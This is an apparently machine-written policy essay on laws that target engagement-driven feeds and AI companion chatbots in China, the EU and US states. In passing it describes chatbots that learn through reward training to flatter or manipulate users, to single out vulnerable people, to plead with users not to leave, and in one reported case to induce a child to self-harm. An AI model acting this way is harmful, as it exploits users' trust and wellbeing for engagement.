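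Critics of the platforms' business model disagree about the remedy. In May 2026, while the European Commission was preparing a consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act, Albert and colleagues called for companies to bear the burden of proof and for a ban on design that puts a company's commercial interests ahead of users' autonomy. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat asked that companies disclose objectives and signals and give regulators access to their experiments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) contributed to their paper, but its own *Digital Fairness in the EU* (2026) calls for bans on deceptive interfaces "without resorting to design mandates" and for limits on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict people's interests or behaviour. EFF does not want platforms to gain more control over their users. Its approach could conflict with that of *Better Feeds*, since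 strict limits on data might remove information that a better feed would use.

ITIF prefers parental controls, industry standards and more research, while trade associations such as NetChoice have challenged state laws in court. ITIF argues that research does not support calling chatbot use an "addiction" or comparing it to smoking. But a rule against optimising for time spent need not assume that users are addicted, and parental controls do not protect adults. ITIF also accepts that some features, such as rewards for daily logins, exploit children's inability to see that a company is manipulating them.

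Researchers' caution partly supports the view that the evidence is too weak for either kind of rule. Edelson, in *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, writes that nobody yet knows exactly how to make social media safer, although feeds clearly pose risks for some users. Moehring and colleagues concede that too little research has traced harms to minors to particular design choices, and that experiments have focused disproportionately on Twitter. These gaps are a strong argument against making every company adopt one particular objective, but they give little reason to oppose mandatory experiments and disclosure, because companies hold much of the missing evidence and waiting will not make them publish it.

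## Bans on designing systems to create dependence

Lawmakers can ban a particular objective without choosing a company's objectives for it. China forbids companies from making user dependence a goal of companion chatbots, and laws in the EU and some US states forbid related kinds of manipulation. Some of these rules ban a purpose, so a regulator has to show what the company was trying to do, while others ban an effect, so the regulator has to show what happened to users or was likely to happen.

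Suppose the managers of a companion app set a target of 5% more daily users, and engineers meet it by rewarding the chatbot for return visits. Some users then stop seeing their friends. The target is useful evidence if the law bans designing a chatbot for the purpose of creating dependence, but the company can reply that people return to a good product. If the law instead bans chatbots that have this effect, the company's reasons don't matter, but the regulator must show that the chatbot led these users to withdraw and that they were not already withdrawing when they downloaded the app.

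### China's ban on dependence as a goal

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, forbid companies from setting up algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The ban therefore covers the model that chooses the outputs as well as the outputs themselves. But the rules do not define addiction or name any signal that a feed is barred from using.

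In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI, which took effect on 15 July. Article 10 comes closer than the 2022 rules to regulating an objective directly. In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies may not have "service goals" of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this as a ban on designing services to do these things. City-Yuwa's wording would more clearly cover a company that pursued dependence through its performance targets without adding any particular feature.

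Article 8 bans conduct involving excessive catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. In City-Yuwa's translation, the catering brings about the dependence and the damage, so a regulator would have to prove that it caused both. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the article with catering and inducing dependence as parallel items. On that reading, flattery that damaged someone's relationships might be a breach even if the person never became dependent. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattery made people less willing to apologise, would then be relevant evidence.

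Duan and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, think the Measures target manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression itself. They explain the rule on dependence as a response to a shift in preferences, since an AI companion that is always patient and positive may change what users expect from other people.

Other articles are much easier to enforce.

| Rule in the Measures | What a regulator would have to show | Where to look |
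|---|---|---|
| No goal of inducing dependence (Article 10) | What the company was trying to achieve | Targets, launch metrics and reward signals |
| No excessive catering that leads to dependence and damages relationships (Article 8) | How the chatbot behaves and what happens to its users | Conversations and studies of users |
| No virtual partners or relatives for minors (Article 14) | That the company offered a minor such a character | A test account |
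| No obstructing a user who asks to leave (Article 19) | That the chatbot kept the conversation going | A test conversation |

The last rule would apply to the companions in Chen and Hiniker's interviews that pleaded with users to stay. The regulator wouldn't need to find out what caused the pleading. Companies must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and show a pop-up or similar notice when they detect signs of dependence.

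The Measures also restrict training on user conversations. The December 2025 draft would have required each user's consent before a company trained a model on their conversations. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, expected the government to soften this rule because almost every Chinese AI company trains on such data. The final text did soften it, requiring separate consent only for sensitive personal information. A company can therefore still reward a chatbot for longer ordinary conversations, provided its aim is not to create dependence.

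### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. An office assistant that users also regularly confide in could therefore be covered.

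The draft did not require the interaction to be ongoing, and Singer and Sheehan pointed out that its definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot. They describe a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed for deciding when a conversation counts as emotional. A system would have to meet two of three conditions: it actively recognises emotions, it changes its replies based on what it recognises, and it has a structured empathetic style. The test applies to behaviour rather than to a type of product. But a large language model can adjust to a user's mood without a separate component for recognising emotions, so an inspector might struggle to tell whether it meets the first condition.

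董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the final text still leaves "emotional interaction" vague. They suggest four indicators, not all of which would be required: whether the exchange continues over time, whether the system adapts to a particular user, whether its emotional responses go beyond the task, and whether the service exists mainly to build a relationship.

Their other main complaint is that the Measures never define a "provider". One company may train a general model on users' ratings, and another may build a companion on it. If the companion flatters its users, both companies contributed, the first by choosing the reward and the second by choosing the product. 董 and 汪 would make the company that deals with users chiefly responsible, and hold the model's developer liable only if it knew or should have known about the risky use and failed to act. This is fair to a developer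 who can't foresee every use, but it could leave nobody answerable for the training objective, since the companion's operator may be unable to change it.

Companies must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a companion service or add companion features to an existing one. They must also do so when new technology substantially changes the service, when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it creates risks to national security or the public interest. The assessment covers training data, time spent, users' ages, complaints and how the company handles emergencies. The list does not include objectives or reward signals, although it ends with a catch-all for other important matters. Separate articles require companies to audit their algorithms and file them with the regulator, but a regulator that relied on the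 safety assessment alone could easily miss a breach of Article 10.

Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, argues in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that the principles still need to become product requirements that someone can carry out and audit. China has often left this to technical standards. Its cybersecurity standards committee asked for submissions on a standard for anthropomorphic AI while the Measures were still in draft.

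### Small fines and a large power

If another law sets a penalty, that penalty applies. Otherwise, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correcting the problem. They can also make the company stop registering new users. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach endangers someone's life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins put the full range of fines at about $1,500 to $30,000.

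These fines alone would deter few companies. An app with 100,000 monthly users, the threshold for an assessment, would earn 1 million yuan a month if users spent an average of 10 yuan each. The largest fine would cost it six days' revenue. A one-month suspension would cost five times as much, even if every user came back afterwards. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed their assessments and filings, and must warn about, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, which gives the state a second way to cut off a service.

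The power to stop a service is therefore the real threat, but it is crude. A regulator may be reluctant to use it against a popular product over moderate flattery. If it does, users will lose AI companions they are attached to, including users the companions were helping.

Chinese regulators acted on companion apps before the Measures. 董 and 汪 cite press reports from June 2025 that the authorities had summoned the operators of AI chat apps after finding that apps including Zhumengdao had serious safety problems and that a chatbot had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Zhumengdao was still running in July 2026, when it announced stronger protection for minors. The case concerned dangerous replies to a child, so it gives little guidance on how a regulator would prove that a company aimed to create dependence. Press reports from the week the Measures took effect described uneven enforcement.

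### What users lost when platforms withdrew companions

Several companies withdrew companion features on or before the day the Measures took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the changes from the companies' notices and press reports.

| Service | Reported change in 2026 | What happened to users' records |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Retired its agent feature on 30 June | No longer shown after the feature closed |
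| Qwen (Alibaba) | Retired agents on 10 or 15 July, depending on the notice | Access ended with the feature; users had to save their records beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Retired agents on 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Continued, with two-hour reminders and blocks in its mode for minors | No retirement |
| Xingye | Continued, with fewer characters for minors and no access for them from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | No retirement |

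Quartz (2026) reported that the new rules were forcing ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw the tools. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not show that the Measures caused any particular withdrawal. The Measures did not require companies to retire companions, and other services, including one of ByteDance's own, continued with changes. Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang as an alternative. One plausible explanation is that a general assistant can avoid most of the new duties by dropping its companions, while a companion app has no other product. Some users suspected instead that ByteDance wanted to move them from free characters to a service that makes more money. The study could not test either explanation.

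The researchers analysed 89 posts on the social media platform RedNote, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, from 10 April to 10 August to find out how users responded. Many users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from saved conversations and character descriptions, and some succeeded. Others found that the new version had the right name and affectionate phrases but had no record of their shared past or described events that never happened. One described the result as losing a lover a second time. Running a model at home gave people more control but required skill and equipment, and one user who was advised to try it did not own a computer.

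Users disagreed about the rules. Some objected that the authorities were treating attachment as an illness and taking away support from people who had little else. Others said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges to keep their companions. Their suggestions included stronger protection for minors, longer notice, complete exports and a way to appeal.

The study can't show how common any of this was. People who post about a lost companion are probably more upset than those who don't, and 31 of the 120 sampled posts were no longer public by the time the researchers collected the discussions. The study also has no information on users' health or social lives before and after, so it can't show whether some were better off without their companions. Still, it identifies a harm that lawmakers should expect from any ban on dependence. If a company responds by closing the service,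 the users the ban is most meant to protect are also likely to suffer most. A regulator could reduce this harm by requiring the company to change the chatbot's training gradually, or to let users export their data and give them long notice of a closure. The Measures require companies to let users copy their conversations and to announce a closure in advance where possible, but they set no minimum notice period.

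### The EU AI Act's "objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by any AI system, whether or not it is a companion. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, this is a far greater financial threat than the Chinese fines. But the regulator has more to prove. Under Article 5(1)(a), it must show that:

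- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but the regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique.

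The Commission's 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques that a company used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final Act covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour. This matters for systems that learn from feedback, because a chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone planning it. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 recognise that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. They take a broader view than the word "purposefully" in the first condition might suggest, but they do not bind the courts.

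The guidelines also apply the vulnerability rule to engagement. One example is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and then offers personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Prohibiting such a game comes close to banning an objective, and a regulator could use the game's reward settings as evidence. An ordinary feed that keeps an adult watching a little longer every night would be a harder case, because the regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique, show that it impaired the person's decisions, and argue that the lost time is a significant harm. The Act's preamble supports the last step by saying that harm can accumulate over time.

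In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argued that the 2021 draft relied on too narrow an idea of manipulation and should take account of how systems change preferences. They also wanted the draft to recognise psychological differences between individuals as vulnerabilities, and to count the loss of people's time and of their right to an unmanipulated opinion as harms.

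The final text addresses only part of this criticism. It covers more techniques than the draft did, and harm no longer has to be physical or psychological. But the list of vulnerabilities omits loneliness and gullibility, so it would not cover many of the people whom a chatbot could learn to single out, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. In those cases, a regulator would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and show that all its conditions are met.

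A test based on decisions is also poorly suited to preference shifts. Someone who has developed a taste for outrage because of a feed may understand what it shows and still choose to keep watching. To show that they would otherwise have decided differently, the regulator needs to know what they would have wanted without the feed, but experiments can provide only an average for a group. It is unclear whether a court would accept an average as proof that a system had distorted behaviour.

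### Children, attachment and dependence

Article 14(1)(a) of the KIDS Act, the EU regulation on children's online safety that the Commission proposed in September 2026, would add a more specific rule against dependence. One objection is that it does not mention model training, so a company might remove pleas to stay from its chatbot's instructions while still rewarding it in training for replies that bring children back the next day. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a rule against dependence can apply whatever causes the dependence. A rule that named particular training methods might also miss a design like Chai's, which selected among finished replies. Lawmakers could meet the objection by stating that the rule covers training, the selection of replies and the choice of which version to launch.

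It is harder to decide when a child's attachment has become dependence. Children are attached to friends, pets and fictional characters, and lawmakers do not usually treat this as a problem. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. Some of them may have been dependent, but others may have been shy or had recently argued with a friend. The shift towards AI in the month-long ChatGPT study may not show dependence either, because people who prefer AI are not dependent on it if they can easily do without it.

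A sensible test would look for loss of control, such as a child trying and failing to cut down, and for damage to other parts of life, such as sleep, schoolwork or friendships, since the child began using the chatbot. Time spent doesn't show either of these, and neither does grief when a companion chatbot disappears, since people also grieve for relationships that were good for them.

Automatic detection of dependence would produce many mistakes even if it were fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of an app's 100,000 users are dependent, and its detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,800 dependent users and 4,900 others, so almost three in four warnings would go to users who aren't dependent. That error rate may be acceptable for a pop-up of the kind China requires, but not for cutting off someone's access. A detector also has to follow users' moods closely,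 which gives the company the information it would need to exploit them. Xin argues more broadly that China still has to define how far platforms may intervene in users' lives.

A regulator can test whether a product encourages dependence without diagnosing individuals, by comparing groups who use differently trained versions and checking whether one group finds it harder to stop. This would suit a ban based on a design's likely effects, though experiments that might make children dependent would be unethical. Companies could instead start from the existing product and test whether a version that puts less pressure on users to stay makes it easier to stop.

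### US state laws

US states have mostly regulated what chatbots do in conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When companies know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break. An earlier version would have required companies to take steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement.

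Under SB 243, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If 1,000 users each won $1,000, the company would pay $1 million, more than thirty times the largest fine under China's Measures. But each user would have to prove that the violation injured them, which may be hard if the violation was a missing reminder.

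New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Its definition of a companion is more concrete than China's. According to 董 and 汪, it identifies companions by personalised memory, unprompted emotional engagement and continuing dialogue. An inspector could test for all three in a few conversations.

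Washington went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. Examples include prompting a child to come back for emotional support, praising the child excessively to prolong use, and acting hurt when the child wants to leave. Parents could find evidence of such techniques in a chat log. The rule on praise still raises the question of why the chatbot praised the child, because it may also do so when the child finishes their homework.

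HB 2225 relies on Washington's consumer protection act for enforcement, which lets both the attorney general and private people sue. Private plaintiffs must show an injury to their business or property. A family might therefore recover money that a child spent on an AI companion, but the child's distress would not be enough by itself.

Singer and Sheehan contrast California's reliance on lawsuits with China's reliance on detailed instructions and central supervision. The threat of damages leaves companies freer to choose how they prevent harm, but a court acts only after someone is hurt and sues. Chinese regulators can act earlier and without a plaintiff. Nobody had tested either approach at scale when Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026.

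President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The order did not pre-empt any of these chatbot statutes, because overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a federal rule made under one. The order also said that the proposed federal law should leave state child-safety protections alone. That exception would fit Washington State's rules for minors well, but would give less protection to the parts of California's and New York's laws that apply to adults.

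## Limits on the data a system may learn from, and off switches for users

To enforce a ban on creating dependence, a regulator has to prove what a company intended or what happened to its users. Lawmakers can remove the need for either proof by restricting the data a system may use, or by giving users a way to turn features off, instead of regulating what the system optimises. New York and California restrict the data that platforms may use to build children's feeds, while the EU relies more on off switches.

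### Feeds for minors in New York and California

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's SB 976 forbid platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to under-18s without a parent's consent. The test in both laws is whether the platform uses information about a user to choose or order the posts that user sees, so a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone is addicted. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an opinion for the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court, Nelson (2025) summarises California's definition as saying that, with some exceptions, platforms can't use any information that minors provide to decide what to show them. New York's attorney general published final rules on 28 July 2026. The table draws on Inside Privacy's summary of them, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*.

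| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Data that makes a feed "addictive" | Information persistently associated with the user or device, or the user's past interactions with other people's posts | Information the user provided, or that is otherwise associated with the user or device |
| Services covered | Platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds, over any six months | Services that offer such a feed as a "significant part" of what they do |
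| Still allowed | Search results, posts the user expressly asks for, use of privacy and accessibility settings, private messages | Much the same, plus the next item in a creator's existing series if it does not play automatically |
| Age checks due from | 25 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

A teenager in either state could still follow a musician, see that musician's new posts and search for more. But the platform could not use the fact that she watched one clip to the end to pick the next. In California, it would also lose the exemption for followed accounts if it added posts chosen using other information about her.

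These definitions cover thoughtful signals, such as survey answers, as well as impulsive ones, such as clicks. A platform that used a teenager's survey answers to predict which posts she would find "worth my time" would be using information associated with her. Without a parent's consent, it could not give her the personalised version of the feed that Moehring and colleagues want as the default for minors. The exception for express requests allows some personalisation, but a request such as "fewer arguments" may be too vague to qualify.

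The laws also leave the objective in place. Suppose half of a platform's teenagers like jazz and half like football, and each clip has the following (invented) probability of a click:

| Clip | Jazz fans | Football fans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Football | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Outrage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A feed that maximises clicks and has data on its users shows each group its favourite kind of clip. Without that data, it shows everyone outrage, and clicks fall from 0.8 to 0.5 per clip. Teenagers would probably use the feed less as a result, but what they see may be worse. Neither definition seems to rule out ranking by general popularity. A platform could use chronological order instead, which sharply reduced use in the 2020 election experiments.

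If a feed can't use a user's history, it can't learn that the user is lonely or easily angered, and it can't test the user's reactions and then exploit them, as the algorithm in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did. But it can still shift the tastes of the whole audience in the same direction.

### Checking users' ages

California's ban has so far applied only to users the platform knows to be minors. From January, a platform must treat every user as a minor unless it has a parent's consent or has reasonably determined that the user is an adult. In New York, platforms will have to check users who claim to be over 17, using methods such as government ID, images or video, or cross-checks of email addresses and phone numbers, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026).

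New York's rules on age checks set standards for accuracy and privacy instead of requiring a particular technology, as ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains. Platforms must have every method certified each year and offer at least one that does not require a government ID. California's draft rules similarly require measurable accuracy, an appeals process and a public report on how the checks work.

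The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that operators with the largest user bases would each spend an average of about $92,000 in the first year: $82,707 on age checks, $4,008 on parental consent and $5,490 on reporting. That is trivial for Meta or YouTube. But the estimate covers only compliance, and a platform could lose far more in advertising revenue if its teenage users spend less time on it.

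Age checks burden adults too. If a platform has 10 million adult users in a state and its check wrongly rejects 2% of them, 200,000 people will have to appeal or do without a personalised feed. Platforms must also collect more information about adults to comply with laws meant to limit what they know about children, although New York's certification includes tests of how companies separate, secure and delete the data.

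California may start late or without final rules. In late November 2026 the state was still reviewing public comments, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has 30 working days to review the rules. If it takes all 30, companies will have to make "reasonable" determinations from 1 January without knowing exactly what the state considers reasonable.

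California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills that limit chatbot sessions and ban teenagers from "addictive" social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Platforms face penalties of up to $50,000 per child for showing under-16s autoplay or algorithmic feeds, and only the state can seek them (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). At the maximum rate, showing these feeds to 1,000 children could cost a platform $50 million, so the penalties could matter much more than the cost of compliance.

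### Whether a personalised feed is speech

The platforms' main defence is the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how platforms moderate content. The majority compared platforms that remove or demote posts under their own standards to newspaper editors, whose choices the Constitution protects. But in a footnote, it did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" without regard to any independent standard for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same question in a separate opinion.

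NetChoice, whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged SB 976. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in force. Judge Nelson wrote that an algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, and that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the stronger the case for protection. An algorithm that merely gives users what they appear to want, he wrote, "probably is not expressive".

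The court did not decide where any particular feed belongs on this spectrum. It held that NetChoice could not argue the point for its members, because the answer depends on how each member's algorithm works. NetChoice also wanted the rules on feeds struck down for everyone, which required showing that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. But it had not established which services the law covered, and Nelson wondered whether ESPN, chess.com and Airbnb were among them.

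The court blocked a rule that hid the number of likes from minors, because it prohibited a particular message. But it upheld a rule that made minors' accounts private by default, because that rule applied regardless of what the posts were about. A limit on data is more likely to survive if it also applies regardless of what posts are about.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube next brought their own cases, with evidence about their own feeds. On 5 August 2026 a federal district judge refused to block the rules on feeds while the cases continue. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) treats moderation and personalisation as separate steps, although the companies said that nobody could separate them. A platform bans nudity because people at the company have decided that it doesn't belong there, and SB 976 doesn't affect that ban. But the platform shows someone cat videos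 because a model has predicted from the person's history that they will watch, without anyone at the company deciding that the videos are good.

The companies argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the model determines what "this" is, so the feed only reflects the user's apparent interests. He also rejected the argument that the law denies teenagers access to other people's speech, because they can still search for any post.

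The companies pointed out that people had chosen to make the algorithms maximise engagement, but Davila found that the companies had not shown this choice to be expressive in itself. If higher courts agree, a state could probably regulate an algorithm's objective as well as limit the data it uses, at least where a feed responds only to behaviour.

The comparison with a mirror can be disputed, though, because a mirror doesn't change what stands in front of it, whereas X's algorithm led people to follow different accounts and shifted some of their political views. Choosing what to maximise can also involve judgement about what is worth showing. YouTube told the court that it optimises for long-term satisfaction, which is a different choice from maximising clicks. Still, a feed can change people without expressing anything, so showing that it influences them does not prove that it is speech.

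Under this reasoning, platforms would also get more protection as they put more of their own values into a ranking. A platform that promoted compassionate posts would have a better claim than one that ranked by predicted clicks. Platforms might add editorial terms to their formulas just to gain protection. Davila anticipated something like this and held that moderating part of a feed does not make the whole feed expressive.

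Precise drafting also helped California. The Ninth Circuit found SB 976 clear enough because its definition of "addictive feed" does not depend on the word "addictive". Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the same court found limits on data use in another state law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, probably too vague to enforce. Those limits depended partly on whether a use of data would be harmful to children, which is harder for a company to judge than whether it is using a child's viewing history.

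The litigation continues. Davila noted that further facts could still show the rules to be unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, because the companies had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026), and California filed its reply in October. On 24 November, Alajaji still expected SB 976 to take effect on 1 January (*New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, 2026).

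### The EU's feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The requirement covers adults as well as children, so nobody has to prove their age to benefit. But the platform can keep the profiled feed as the default, and the alternative need not be chronological. A feed ranked by nationwide popularity would qualify, even if it was still optimised for engagement.

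An off switch is also of little use if the setting doesn't last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember its Dutch users' choice of feed and make the non-profiled option easier to reach. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

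This kind of breach is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can choose the feed without profiling, close the app, reopen it and see which feed appears. The court did not have to assess Meta's motives, its ranking formula or the effect on anyone's preferences.

Reliable figures on how many people use such switches are scarce. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. That share is probably higher than on many services, because X puts the chronological feed in a tab beside the algorithmic one. It may also not apply to people who did not volunteer for a study. The default matters a lot if few people change their settings. If one user in ten changes them, an off switch removes profiling for at most 10% of users, whereas a feed that starts without profiling removes it for at least 90%.

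### The Digital Fairness Act's off switch

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend off switches from profiling to addictive features. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using a service many days in a row, and some interactions with AI, including simulated relationships. It would mostly require companies to let people turn these features off, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The proposal also recognises that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision, so consumer law would protect the choice to keep scrolling even when the user buys nothing.

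An off switch makes sense for autoplay because the company can stop the next video from starting without changing anything else, and an inspector can see the result at once. A simulated relationship is harder to switch off. A company might use the model's instructions to remove pet names and declarations of love from an office assistant, but training would still have shaped how the model responds to loneliness or praise. In a companion app, the relationship is the product, so turning it off may amount to closing the account. The people most attached to a companion are also probably the least likely to use the switch.

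The proposal gives regulators stronger tools than many earlier consumer laws. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a breach of the new digital duties would count as unfair in itself, so a regulator would not have to show that it had distorted consumers' choices. The Commission could investigate widespread breaches across the EU and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In cases that national authorities pursue together, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

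Companies could try to comply formally and then wear users down. The DFA has an anti-circumvention rule, and its new list of banned designs includes making refusal deliberately complicated and repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. A platform that asked users every evening whether they wanted autoplay back would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. It is less clear whether one reminder a month would be acceptable.

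Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the network European Digital Rights, welcomes the bans on certain designs but argues that Article 17 leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them using a product. She compares the off switches to cookie banners, which companies made difficult to get through and people then blamed on the law. An earlier paper by Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default.

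The Commission considered that option for all users but rejected it in its impact assessment, partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are seldom typical users. The Commission's concern about consumers' experience is not decisive either, since people who like autoplay could turn it on.

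Companies might also use the off switch as a defence. A feature might break the general ban on manipulative interfaces even if users can disable it, and Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to make this explicit. Apple, Google and TikTok object that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). Goutbeek concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that the designs have spread anyway.

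According to the impact assessment, the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The figure covers the measures together, so it does not show how much the off switches would contribute, which could be little if few people use them.

The DFA would limit data directly in some places. It would ban advertising based on profiling if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, and restrict personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people. The Commission did not propose similar limits on the data used for the features that keep people watching advertisements. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Companies would have twelve months to comply after the law entered into force.

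### Chatbots' memory and users' consent

Article 14(1)(b) of the EU's proposed KIDS Act would limit how a chatbot reuses a minor's earlier conversations. One good reason for this is that a companion chatbot with a record of a child's quarrel with a parent can bring it up whenever the child is about to end the chat. Memory could also help a chatbot single out susceptible users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

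But a chatbot's memory of past conversations can also protect a child. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how many painkillers are safe to take. A chatbot without access to Monday's conversation may give a routine answer about doses. Lawmakers could allow a company to keep a short safety note while forbidding it to use the rest of the conversation to personalise replies. The company would still hold very sensitive information about the child, and an inspector would have to check that the note affected only safety decisions.

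Memory affects what one user sees, while training on conversations can affect every user. A law meant to limit both should name both. Like China, the EU does not always require consent for training. The European Data Protection Board accepted in a December 2024 opinion that companies may sometimes train models on personal data without consent, if their legitimate interests outweigh the effects on the people concerned.

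Consent protects privacy better than it protects preferences. Someone who refuses to share their conversations still talks to a model trained on everyone else's. Consent can even make the objective worse. In the earlier example, 60 raters in 100 preferred a flattering answer, and the reward model put it ahead by 0.41. Suppose half of the 40 who preferred the blunt answer refuse to share their data, while everyone else agrees. Now 60 of the remaining 80 prefer flattery:

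score gap = ln(60/20) ≈ 1.10

The reward for flattery has more than doubled, although nobody's taste has changed. If the people who like flattery were more likely to refuse consent, the reward would fall instead. Either way, a regulator who relies on consent leaves the composition of the training data, and therefore the objective, to chance.

### How an inspector could check the data

Inspectors can test some limits on data without access to a company's code. To check whether a feed for minors uses viewing history, they could open two accounts with the same age, location and followed creators, then watch hours of outrage videos on one and jazz on the other. If the two feeds later differ more than the feeds of two untouched accounts do, the platform is probably using viewing history. Such a test can provide evidence of a violation but can't prove compliance, because the platform might use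 the data only after weeks of activity or only for some users.

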